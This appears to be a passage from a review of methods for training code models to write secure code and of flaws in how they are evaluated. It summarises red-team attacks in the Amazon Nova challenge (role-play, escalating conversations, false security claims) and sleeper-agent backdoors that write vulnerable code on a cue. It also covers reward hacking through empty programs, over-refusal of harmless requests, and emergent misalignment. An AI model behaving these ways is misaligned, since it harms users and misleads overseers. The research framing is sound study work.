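Both models lost the most when the advice was reversed. This change may not belong among the allowed ones, because a model that follows a comment to leave out a check is partly doing what the developer asked. The informal questions are a fairer test of robustness, and SVEN lost three times as much as SafeCoder on them.

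The model following the reversed advice does not fully explain the losses, however. With SVEN's vulnerable prefix, reversing the advice raised the security rate from 35.2 to 46.3 percent. A model that simply followed the reversed advice would have written more vulnerable code with either prefix. It seems more likely that unfamiliar comments weaken the influence of both prefixes.

The smaller losses may be due to chance, because Tessa and colleagues ran each test only once, with a fixed random seed. But GPT-4o made one kind of change at a time and did not search for the most damaging wording, so a determined attacker could probably do more harm. The rates are also based on CodeQL alone and do not account for whether the code works, which the paper tests separately.

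### CodeFort and changes of wording

Unlike SVEN and SafeCoder, CodeFort, a method from Amazon's AI laboratory, trained on altered prompts. Zhang and colleagues wanted code models to keep solving a problem when its description contains a typo, a variable is renamed or a line breaks in a different place.

They took programs from The Stack and gave a quarter of them a second copy with up to two random changes. The model trains on both copies, but the loss skips any typos and useless code that the changes inserted, so the model learns to cope with them without learning to write them. A KL term then compares the model's predictions on the two copies at each token that the changes left alone:

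$$\mathcal{L}_{ALP}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid \tilde x_{<\tilde u_i})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<u_i})\big)$$

Here *x* is the original program, *x̃* is the changed copy, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> and *ũ*<sub>*i*</sub> are the positions of the same unchanged token in each. Another KL term penalizes the model if its predictions shift when some variable and function names are hidden.

Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of CodeGen on 1,138 programming problems. For each type of change, they counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all ten altered versions.

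| Model | Original | Ordinary further training | Altered programs mixed in | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 13.7% | 20.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| CodeGen-2B | 11.7% | 16.7% | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| CodeGen-350M | 4.3% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 12.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on altered programs, and the extra loss terms added between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The gain was largest for changes to the code itself, such as renamed variables, where CodeGen-6B rose from 2.6 percent with ordinary training to 27.7 percent. On unaltered problems, the two larger models' solve rates were 1 to 2 points lower than with ordinary training, and the smallest model's was 1 point higher.

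Contrastive learning did not help much here. Zhang and colleagues added a loss that pulled together the internal vectors of a program and its altered copy and pushed apart those of unrelated programs, but the smallest model's score rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 percent.

CodeFort draws its changes at random, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. The worst case matters only in testing, where the result depends on the worst of ten versions. CodeFort also targets correctness, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure security. A robust model can still be insecure. If it gives `await` a probability of 0.70 in the original `html_content`, the KL term encourages it to do the same in every reworded version, so it will leave out the escaping call just as often.

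The same method might still help with security if the answers in the training data were secure. Each secure program would then come with many versions of its prompt, which SVEN seems to need, given its loss on informal questions.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

A more direct approach is to have attackers target a model, retrain it on the failures they find, and repeat the process. ProSec also trains a model on mistakes it has provoked, but it uses tasks written in advance instead of live opponents. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 university competition, provided live opponents, and PurpCode was one of the entries.

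*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes a contest in which Amazon gave the defending teams a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they could modify. They could add other models with up to 800 million parameters in total, but the language model had to write the answers, and the rules banned static analyzers and systems that adapt themselves. Attacking teams then tried to get vulnerable code or help with cyberattacks from the defenders' assistants.

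Amazon's staff also sent harmless requests, to penalize assistants that protected themselves by refusing. Peng, Zhao and colleagues report in *SECURELION* that some of these requests deliberately contained phrases typical of attacks, so a defender could not tell harmless requests from malicious ones by wording alone. Any Python code in an answer to a malicious request counted as a failure, even if the code was harmless.

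All three teams below used Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru to check their training data and to score their models, so their results have the same circularity as those of DiSCo and REAL. None reports exploit tests.

### Hokie Tokie

The Virginia Tech team's entry, Hokie Tokie, came second in the first tournament and first in the second. Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025), in *Data is All You Need (Almost)*, describe the cycle:

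1. **Collect failures.** The team keeps the conversations in which attackers, human or automated, got the current model to write code that CodeGuru flags.
2. **Repair them.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet edits only the flagged lines, and CodeGuru checks the result. This repeats until no warning remains.
3. **Create related cases.** Claude identifies the tactics the attacker used, then writes three new conversations that combine them with other tactics and weaknesses. The assistant's answers in these conversations are secure.
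4. **Retrain.** Amazon's original model goes through supervised fine-tuning on everything collected so far.

Repeating the cycle matters because attackers adapt. Direct malicious requests were common in the second tournament, but in later practice rounds attackers used more role-play and false claims about security.

The table shows the share of requests that produced flagged code. DPO started from the round 2 model, while the final system came from a new round of supervised training without DPO.

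| Requests | Amazon's model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 and DPO | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tasks that invite a flaw | 27.8% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| More explicit invitations | 32.1% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Requests that beat earlier versions | 67.5% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Conversations that escalate gradually | 37.0% | 34.1% | 28.4% | 37.0% | 11.4% |

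Zeng and colleagues conclude that refining the data helped more than adding DPO. The last two rows support this, since DPO made the model slightly worse on these attacks and the final system was far better. But the first two rows don't, because DPO brought the model almost level with the final system on common tasks and made it much better than the final system on explicit invitations.

The comparison is also uneven because DPO did not use the attack data from the last round, and the final system combines two models, one of which refuses suspicious requests before they reach the other. The tournaments and automated attacks that supplied the hard test requests also supplied much of the final training data, so some of the improvement may not extend to new attacks. Zeng and colleagues present the rounds as a step-by-step test of each addition, but they attribute the fall to 10.7 percent to the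 first round in their text and to the second in their table.

On HumanEval, which tests whether code works, the first-round model solved 94.0 percent of problems, the second-round model 87.8 percent and the final system 73.8 percent. On the team's main set of programming tasks, though, the final system did slightly better than the second-round model.

### AlquistCoder

Kobza and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University, relied more on DPO because it also shows a model what to avoid. Many of their preference pairs came from attacks, with the model's vulnerable answer as the rejected response and a secure answer from Claude as the preferred one.

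One of their automated attackers approximates the maximum in the formula. It starts with requests that target weaknesses the model often produces, then writes variations of those requests. CodeGuru checks the model's answers, and the variations that worked become the starting points for the next round. Students and researchers also attacked the model through a website, and CodeGuru scanned every Python program the model wrote for them.

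| Stage | Secure answers | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's model | 42.8% | 38.8% | 0% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 73.6% | 17% | 26.0% | 57.2% |
| DPO, first version | 90.0% | 10% | 36.5% | 56.9% |
| DPO, second version | 91.2% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 55.3% |

*The refused requests were harmless ones that followed malicious requests in the same conversation.*

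AlquistCoder's security rate rose by 16 points between supervised training and the first version with DPO. Yin and colleagues saw almost no gain from DPO after supervised training, but they used the same pairs for both stages. The two results are compatible because AlquistCoder's DPO stage introduced new data from the model's own failures as well as a new loss. The data may have mattered more than the loss, as Zeng and colleagues believe.

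AlquistCoder also has two guardrails. One classifies requests, and the other checks finished code and can trigger a new version. All the AlquistCoder rows in the table include them, so the rows do not show what training alone achieved at each stage. The guardrails seem to improve the final model's pass rate only slightly. On CyberSecEval 2, it passed 92.6 percent of the instruction tasks without them and 94.0 percent with them, while false refusals on a related test rose from 3.9 to 12 percent. The automated attacker is a weaker measure because the DPO data included its earlier successes.

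*AlquistCoder* (Kobza, Černý and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper with the same short title, applied the approach to Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Training again consisted of supervised training followed by DPO, on examples generated from lists of weaknesses, programming topics and malicious intentions. The paper reports fewer vulnerability patterns than in the base model and in other models of similar or larger size. These results also come from a static analyzer, but the team has released the model, the data and two new benchmarks, so others can check them.

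### SecureLion

SecureLion, built by a Columbia University team under Jinjun Peng, who also led the work on CWEval, passes each finished program to a second model that looks for flaws and rewrites the code. The team chose this over training the assistant to write secure code in the first place, which they argue is hard because a vulnerable program and its fix may differ by a few characters. Small edits cause the same difficulty for DPO. The team trained the repair model on 122,000 examples, including 23,000 safe programs that it should leave unchanged.

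SecureLion has the most independent test of the three. The team replayed 5,000 turns from the third tournament, which it had not seen during development. Amazon's model wrote vulnerable code in 1,541 of them and SecureLion in 317, a reduction of 79 percent. The repair model accounted for most of the reduction but also caused a 3.9 percent drop in working code. Live attackers might have done better, because replayed ones cannot respond to a new defense.

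These results provide little evidence about adversarial training for secure code. Peng and colleagues ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, but they did so to teach the assistant to recognize malicious requests. The repair model learned from flawed code on GitHub and simplified versions of that code, not from attacks on the assistant.

### The missing comparison

None of the three teams isolated the effect of adversarial training on ordinary insecure code. That would require training two copies of one model with the same loss and the same number of examples, one on requests that had made the model write insecure code and the other on requests drawn at random from the same kinds of task. Both copies would then be tested against new attackers, using exploit tests to check the code. Bielik and Vechev measured the effect of adversarial training separately, but for type prediction. The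 results from Hokie Tokie and AlquistCoder make it plausible that training on a model's failures reduces them, but don't show how much of the gain came from searching for failures and how much from having more examples of secure code.

Deliberately planted flaws may be harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, in one case by writing vulnerable code, and found that this behavior could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. Anthropic's follow-up that year, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, found that a linear probe could usually detect when such a model was about to misbehave, though this does not remove the behavior.

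## What remains of the security gains when the code must also work

A model can lower its vulnerability count by writing less code, or code that does not run. An empty function contains nothing for an attacker to exploit or a static analyzer to flag. Yao and colleagues saw a model start writing empty programs when clean analyzer results were its only reward. SVEN and SafeCoder were not rewarded for empty code, but their developers tested security on one set of programs and function on another, so the published results can't rule out security gains from missing or broken code.

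### Working programs that stopped working

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) checked the same programs for both security and correctness. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't change the model's weights. One is Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, which steers the output toward required pieces of code, such as a bounds check. The other is PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until the analyzer Bandit gives no more warnings.

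The tasks came from two Python datasets. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with unit tests. SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 tasks prone to security flaws. The original version of that dataset had no unit tests, so Dai and colleagues had a language model write test inputs and ran the reference programs to get the expected outputs. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, Bearer, all found no flaws.

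The table uses BigCodeBench figures from an earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025). It gives the share of tasks solved by each untrained model for which the trained model's program had no warnings but failed the unit tests.

| Model | Solved with a flaw: SVEN | Solved with a flaw: SafeCoder | Solved securely: SVEN | Solved securely: SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
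| CodeLlama-7B | 18.8% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.6% | 1.0% | 33.9% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 13.7% | 59.5% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3% | 13.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| StarCoder-1B | 40.0% | 0% | 68.4% | 52.6% |

Breaking a program inflates the security score only if the program had a security flaw, because a warning then becomes a pass. SVEN had this effect on nearly half of DeepSeek-Coder's flawed programs, but on fewer than 3 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder's. Breaking a secure program doesn't change the security score, so that loss shows up only in the unit tests, and it was the larger loss for every model.

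Some of these percentages are based on very few programs. Those for StarCoder's flawed programs are all multiples of 20, which suggests that there were only about five such programs. Constrained decoding broke 80 percent of them, one of the study's most striking figures, but that may mean only four programs.

The table also counts only losses, leaving out tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model solved. SafeCoder broke a fifth of Qwen2.5-Coder's secure programs, yet the trained model's secure-pass@1 did not differ significantly from the untrained model's (p = 0.74), so it must have gained about as many programs on other tasks.

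The net results are better evidence. On BigCodeBench, Dai and colleagues report lower secure-pass@1 for both training methods, and the change was significant in eight of the ten combinations of method and model. On SecCodePLT+ it was significant in only two of the ten, possibly because scores there were already low, with even GPT-4o solving only 8.7 percent of the tasks.

Secure-pass@1 treats a program that fails one test as a complete failure, although a developer could often repair it easily. Dai and colleagues therefore added a score, SAFE, that gives partial credit. A program with a warning gets zero, and a program without one that passes a share *q* of its tests gets

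$$\text{SAFE}=\frac{e^{q}-1}{e-1}$$

A solution that passes half of the tests scores 0.38. Seven of the ten changes on BigCodeBench were still significant under this scoring, so near misses don't explain the losses.

Other factors might explain part of these results. CodeQL rated nearly all of the untrained models' programs as secure, so training could do little to reduce the flaws it detects. SVEN's published prefixes fit only a few older models, so Dai and colleagues presumably had to train new ones, and badly chosen settings could have made the results worse. Dai and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with the model before any of this training, whereas He and colleagues compared it with a model given the same training minus the security pairs. Some of the loss that Dai and colleagues measured for SafeCoder may therefore come from the ordinary instruction data.

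### Deleted code and junk output

One BigCodeBench task asks for a function that creates a number of text files in a given directory, writes a random digit into each and moves the cursor back to the start. DeepSeek-Coder's program did all this and passed the tests. It also accepted any directory name, which Dai and colleagues count as path traversal (CWE-22). With constrained decoding, the model wrote only this, apart from the imports and one comment:

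```python
def task_func(directory, n_files):
    return n_files
```

The function creates no files, so it passes every security check. Whether the first program had a flaw is debatable, because the task calls for a function that writes wherever the caller specifies. When an analyzer flags behavior that the task requires, a model can get a clean result only by failing the task.

Dai and colleagues read all of DeepSeek-Coder's cases on BigCodeBench in which a working program with a security flaw was replaced by a broken program that triggered no warnings. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

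| Method | Cases | Flagged part deleted | Junk output | Unrelated to the task | Flaw missed by the analyzers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion accounts for 143 of the 183 cases. The junk included the word "task" repeated. The last column covers programs with missing imports or other gaps. SafeCoder had the fewest cases, but a quarter of those programs neither worked nor were secure, and all three analyzers had missed a flaw in them.

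Dai and colleagues also read a sample of programs that Mistral had written with SVEN and judged 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of these, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used as a judge, flagged every program in the sample, including the 21 without a flaw.

Constrained decoding and PromSec can also produce broken code, even though they don't change the model's weights. In experiments on *RealSec-bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real projects, general security instructions in the prompt often led to code that did not compile, and they did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities.

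### From 66 percent to 7 percent

Tessa and colleagues, who tested SVEN and SafeCoder with reworded comments, also tested both methods on unaltered prompts. They requested ten completions for each of 67 unfinished Python programs from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose tests check function and security together. They evaluated the results separately with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the benchmark's tests. The percentages below are shares of the 670 completions requested, so missing output counts as a failure.

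| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| Did not run | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Passed the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Reported as secure and working | 7.0% | 10.2% |

Tessa and colleagues write that 66.3 percent of SVEN's code was secure according to CodeQL, but 7.0 percent was both secure and working. For SafeCoder they give a drop from 54.6 to 10.2 percent, though their table lists 54.6 percent as the Bandit figure and 64.8 percent as the CodeQL figure.

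More seriously, the last row should count only programs that all four judges accepted, but its figures are higher than the share that passed the tests, which is impossible under that rule. SVEN could score at most 5.8 percent and SafeCoder at most 3.0 percent. The row almost exactly matches GPT-4o's verdicts, so it probably reflects those more than agreement among the judges.

Requiring several judges to agree produces low figures even for good code, because one mistaken rejection fails a program. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are secure and working, and each of three judges wrongly rejects a fifth of those 40. If their mistakes are independent, only about 20 of the 40 pass. One strict judge can also largely determine the result, and GPT-4o rejected roughly nine in ten of the completions it judged.

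Models without security training would also lose programs under this rule, but Tessa and colleagues did not score any. The fall from 66.3 to 7.0 percent comes from scoring the same programs in two different ways, so it can't show that training failed. SVEN's 7 percent would be an improvement if its base model, CodeGen, scored 4 percent without the training, but if CodeGen scored 15 percent, the training would have done serious harm. SVEN and SafeCoder can't be ranked against each other either, because SafeCoder ran on a different model, CodeLlama-7B.

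Some of the tests would probably reject any model's code. One prompt asks for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with `cPickle`, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it loads. The test sends tokens in JSON, a format `cPickle` cannot read. It also accepts only one exact sentence as the reply to a forged token. A model that follows the prompt will fail this test with or without security training.

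Fu and colleagues did include the untrained model when they tested SVEN on their own benchmark, CodeGuard+.

| Model | Security rate | Secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, untrained | 53.7% | 26.1% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 71.9% | 29.1% |

When the code also had to work, SVEN's score fell by more than half and the untrained model's fell by half. SVEN's advantage shrank from 18 points to 3, and its pass@1 was 6.9 points lower than the untrained model's. On this evidence, the training helped a little, but much less than the security rate alone suggests.

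Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, argue that SVEN's 29.1 percent is an upper bound, because additional analyzers would reject more programs. This is a fair point about the score, but the untrained model's 26.1 percent would fall too, so SVEN's lead could shrink or grow.

Results on other models vary. SVEN raised secure-pass@1 for three of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, while SafeCoder did worse than the untrained model in every SecCoderX comparison. Huang and colleagues and the SecCoderX team were each promoting their own method. Dai and colleagues, who were not promoting one, found losses for both SVEN and SafeCoder.

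### What separate benchmarks miss

SVEN and SafeCoder both tested whether the generated code worked, using HumanEval and, for SafeCoder, MBPP, and found mostly small losses. Dai and colleagues found larger losses, but the findings are compatible because HumanEval's problems are too simple to give a model much opportunity to write a vulnerability.

Suppose training leads a model to answer every request for a database query with an empty function. HumanEval contains no such requests, so the model's pass@1 there stays the same. On the security benchmark, CodeQL finds no vulnerabilities in the empty functions, so the security rate rises. Neither score shows that the model no longer writes working database queries. Running unit tests on the security tasks would reveal this.

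Researchers have since largely accepted this criticism. DeepGuard, REAL, SecCoderX and FALCON were each scored for function and security on the same tasks. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise says static scoring is not enough to show that code is both usable and secure.

Newer benchmarks also make it easier to score code on both security and function. *SECODEPLT*, a newer version of the dataset for which Dai and colleagues had to write unit tests, includes test cases and working exploits. It has more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java and C/C++.

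### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives the same tasks to versions of one model with and without the security training, and counts the programs that both work and withstand an attack. Published security rates can't replace this test, because each method's developers chose their own tasks and analyzers. If the training includes ordinary data, as SafeCoder's does, the test should also include a version of the model trained on the ordinary data alone.

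Exploit tests would catch many of the flaws that analyzers miss, but the tests need checking too. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), CodeSecEval's creators check theirs by giving each task a secure program that must pass every test and an insecure one that must fail at least one security test. They also dropped five tasks whose descriptions allowed several quite different secure solutions. The later *Toward Secure Code Generation* puts the benchmark at 255 tasks, up from the 180 available to Tessa and colleagues.

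The login-token task shows why a reference program is not enough to validate a benchmark task. The author knew what the test expected, but a model sees only the prompt. Someone who has read only the prompt should therefore try each task before it goes into a benchmark.

The results should also separate incorrect code from vulnerable code. In tests by Tessa and colleagues, 27.6 percent of SVEN's completions ran but failed, and the published figures don't show whether they behaved incorrectly or allowed an attack.

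The number of tasks and samples matters because the gains are small. On CodeGuard+, which has 91 tasks, a score of 29 percent based on one program per task has a margin of error of about nine points either way, three times SVEN's gain on the benchmark. Testing both models on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, and drawing several programs per task reduces the effect of chance. But ten completions for each of 67 programs are not 670 independent results, because completions of the same program tend to succeed or fail together.

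Neither re-evaluation fully measures this uncertainty. Dai and colleagues ran most experiments once, since a full run takes 430 hours on a high-end GPU. They repeated the Qwen experiments three times and got consistent results. Tessa and colleagues report zero variance for SVEN and SafeCoder because they fixed the random seed, so every run produced the same programs. A different seed would have produced different programs.

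Le and colleagues' comparison of security rewards comes close to meeting these requirements because it used repeated runs and independent tests, but it did not include SVEN or SafeCoder.

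## Whether the trained preference carries over to new weaknesses, larger programs and other behavior

Training on the two versions of `html_content` could teach a model to call `markupsafe.escape` before putting text on a web page. It could also teach the broader principle that untrusted text needs cleaning before another program interprets it. Either lesson would raise the model's score on cross-site scripting tasks, but only the principle would help with log injection, where cleaning means removing line breaks. To find out which lesson the model learned, researchers have to test it on something its training data lacked.

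### Weaknesses outside the training data

He and Vechev tested SVEN on two sets of weaknesses that its training pairs did not cover. He and colleagues later took SafeCoder's held-out tasks from the same source. The table gives CodeQL security rates without and with security training. For SafeCoder, "without" means ordinary instruction tuning.

| Method and model | Trained weaknesses | Held-out weaknesses |
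|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (4 held out) | 59.1%, 92.3% | 53.4%, 77.1% |
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (13 held out) | 59.1%, 92.3% | 49.1%, 57.3% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 62.9%, 92.1% | 61.4%, 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 66.6%, 91.2% | 49.3%, 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 | 69.9%, 90.9% | 63.3%, 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 63.1%, 89.6% | 57.7%, 67.4% |

SVEN raises the share of generated code that is secure by 33 percentage points on the weaknesses it was trained on, but by only 24 points on one set of held-out weaknesses and 8 on another. SafeCoder gains 21 to 29 points on trained weaknesses but, except with Mistral, almost nothing on others. He et al. acknowledge that SafeCoder does not generalize strongly.

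A few tasks account for most of SVEN's improvement. In the first set of tasks, it did much better on one buffer-overflow task (CWE-119), on loading untrusted data (CWE-502) and on two tasks involving hard-coded passwords (CWE-798), but 19.9 points worse on a file-permissions task (CWE-732). In the second set, it did clearly better on five of the 17 tasks.

Some held-out weaknesses are also close relatives of trained ones. CWE-119 is the catalog's parent category for out-of-bounds reads and writes, and SVEN trained on both. In the version of these tasks that Huang and colleagues used, one CWE-119 task requires the model to return the array value at an index the user supplies, as do the tasks for out-of-bounds reads. A model that learned to check the index from training on out-of-bounds reads can therefore pass the CWE-119 task without having learned any broader principle.

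*RESCUE* (2025), which retrieves security knowledge for the model without changing its weights, found the same pattern. It gained an average of 3.9 points on weaknesses missing from its knowledge base and more on those included. The paper attributes the transfer partly to the similarity between kinds of buffer overflow.

Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on 12 tasks covering four held-out weaknesses. They report that a high share of DeepGuard's working programs were still secure, while SVEN's share dropped more on some models, but they give no figures in the text. DeepGuard's table of token values may explain part of this. It makes tokens such as `NULL` and `if` more likely regardless of the weakness, which could help even if the model learned nothing general.

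### Training at the point of the mistake

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, tried to improve transfer with a DPO-style method called Tree-like Self-Play (TSP). A language model marks the places in a secure function where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw, such as just before the name of a string-copying function. The model in training then writes a continuation from such a place. Training treats the original function as the preferred answer and the continuation as the rejected one, with the model from the previous round as the reference. The published algorithm does not check that the continuation is insecure, so it sometimes penalizes good code.

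The training data covered 110 types of weakness in C and C++. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities found when the models wrote code for 40 other types.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Self-play without marked places | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

TSP cut the count by 47 percent for CodeLlama, but by only 13 and 14 percent for the two Qwen models. Supervised training on secure functions increased the count for both Qwen models. It also raised the larger one's HumanEval score from 51.6 to 73.3 percent, so that model may have written fuller programs with more code to flag. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge C and C++ code and did not test whether the programs worked, so these counts are weak evidence.

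They also claim that TSP carries over from C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. However, their CodeLlama counts for those four languages, 115 untrained and 94 with TSP, are identical to their counts for C and C++, so at least one set is probably a mistake. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that its reinforcement learning method still needs systematic testing in more languages.

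### Learning to look for weaknesses

The best evidence that a model can learn something general comes from *SecPI*, a method that doesn't use preference pairs. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave 1,327 ordinary Python tasks to DeepSeek-R1, with a prompt that told it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code and then revise it. They then trained other reasoning models on the resulting reasoning and code, without the security prompt. The trained models went through possible weaknesses without being asked.

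On CWEval's tasks in languages other than Python, the share of programs that both worked and withstood attack rose by 4.5 to 14 points across four models. Wang and colleagues also trained QwQ-32B separately on two groups of weaknesses. Training on injection flaws raised the same measure on memory-safety tasks by 8.9 points according to the paper's table, or 9.9 according to its abstract. Training on memory safety raised it on injection tasks by 24.8 points. The absolute scores in that table can't be right, because the share of all programs that work and are secure exceeds the share of working programs that are secure. Wang and colleagues probably swapped the two rows of scores, which wouldn't affect the gains.

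One of their ablations helps to explain the transfer. The untrained model wrote its most secure code when the prompt named the right CWEs for each task. But training on reasoning produced with that prompt worked much worse than training on reasoning in which the teacher had to find the CWEs itself. Training apparently helped by teaching the model to search for weaknesses. QwQ-32B had presumably learned about buffer overflows in pretraining, and the injection examples trained it to use what it had learned.

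SVEN and SafeCoder train on finished code, which includes the call that escapes the input but not the reasoning that led to it. This could be why they transfer less than SecPI, although SecPI also used much larger models and exploit tests instead of CodeQL.

### From single functions to whole applications

SecPI is also the only one of these methods whose developers tested it on complete applications. They used BaxBench, in which a model has to write the whole backend of a web service. At first, too few of the backends worked to reveal any change in security, so Wang and colleagues trained the models on backend tasks before adding the security training.

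| Average gain from SecPI | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Secure share of working programs | +23.1 points | +23.3 points |
| Working and secure | +9.3 points | +2.3 points |

The trained preference for secure code carried over to larger programs almost unchanged, but it produced few additional usable applications. For QwQ-32B, the strongest model, the share of applications that both worked and withstood attack rose from about 18 to 22 percent.

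In BaxBench, a model writes an application in one pass, whereas a coding agent edits an existing project, reads its other files and runs its tests. None of the papers on SVEN, SafeCoder, DeepGuard, TSP or SecPI reports a test on agent work of this kind. Huang and colleagues say their evaluation misses flaws that span several files. FALCON improved agents' patches on SusVibes, but it did not train the model that wrote them.

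TSP's results on different weaknesses suggest that larger programs will be difficult. It did well on cross-site scripting and unchecked return values, where the unsafe choice and its effect are close together. It did poorly on programs that use memory after releasing it, where many harmless-looking steps can separate the unsafe choice from its effect.

Missing authorization (CWE-862) is harder still. Consider a function that returns an invoice:

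```python
def get_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    return db.invoices.get(invoice_id)
```

Whether this function is secure depends on the project it is used in. If customers should see only their own invoices, it is vulnerable because it lets any customer read everyone else's. It is secure if only the accounting department can reach it, or if an earlier part of the program has already checked the user's rights.

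In a training pair made from an access-control fix, the secure version would add a comparison such as `invoice.owner_id == user.id`. SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss would not help, because the fix only inserts code. The other losses could make the model more likely to write the comparison, but the rule is specific to one project. In another project, managers may need access too, and the same check would lock them out. To write the right check, a model needs information about who is allowed to see what, which is in other files, in the specification or nowhere in the code. Reasoning like SecPI's could prompt the model to look for that information, but it would still have to be available somewhere.

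### Whether later training undoes it

Developers often continue to train a model after its security training. The papers on these five methods do not test whether a model's security lasts when it is later fine-tuned on ordinary programming data. Some of the methods are designed in ways that avoid the problem. SafeCoder mixes its security pairs into the ordinary data, and SecPI puts the security stage last. SVEN's prefixes fit one frozen set of weights, so anyone who updates the model would probably have to train new prefixes.

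Indirect evidence suggests that the effect of later training on security depends on its goal. In He and colleagues' experiments, ordinary instruction tuning raised the security rates of all six pretrained models by 3 to 10 points, even without security examples. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on unit tests alone made the generated code less secure. These models had no earlier security training of this kind, so the results show how far later training can move the vulnerability rate, but not whether a trained preference would persist through it.

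Researchers have more evidence on how later fine-tuning affects refusals than on how it affects a preference for secure code. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless data, could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. A preference for secure code could fade in the same way, so developers should repeat their security tests after every later stage of training.

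### Insecure code and behavior outside programming

Training on code can also change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies a vulnerable program without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

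To narrow down the cause, one set of control models was trained on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, such as for a computer security class. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither set showed the effect, which was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The second control suggests that the vulnerable code matters less than what it implies about the assistant, which in the main experiment harms a user who trusts it. In *Conditional misalignment*, however, the educational framing did not always prevent harmful answers from GPT-4.1, which weakens the evidence from this control.

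Researchers have proposed two further explanations. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that the training strengthens a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, so the model answers other questions as such a character might. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may normally suppress that pattern.

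These experiments trained models to write insecure code, while preference training makes insecure code less likely. Of the methods here, SVEN's vulnerable prefix is the closest equivalent, and He and Vechev tested it only on programming. If many of the programs in a dataset are vulnerable but mislabeled as secure, supervised training on them also resembles Betley and colleagues' setup, although nearly all of their examples contained insecure code.

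The converse, that training on secure code improves other behavior, has been only partly tested. The OpenAI researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove the misaligned answers. This shows that training on secure code can reverse the misalignment, but not that it improves a model that was never misaligned. Betley and colleagues' secure-code control doesn't settle this either, because a model that gives almost no misaligned answers has little room to improve.

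SafeCoder provides a little more evidence by testing its models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, adding the security data changed the scores by between −2.1 and +3.0 points, with an average close to zero. These results show no sign of a general benefit, although truthfulness is only one part of good behavior.

### Political terms in DeepSeek-R1's prompts

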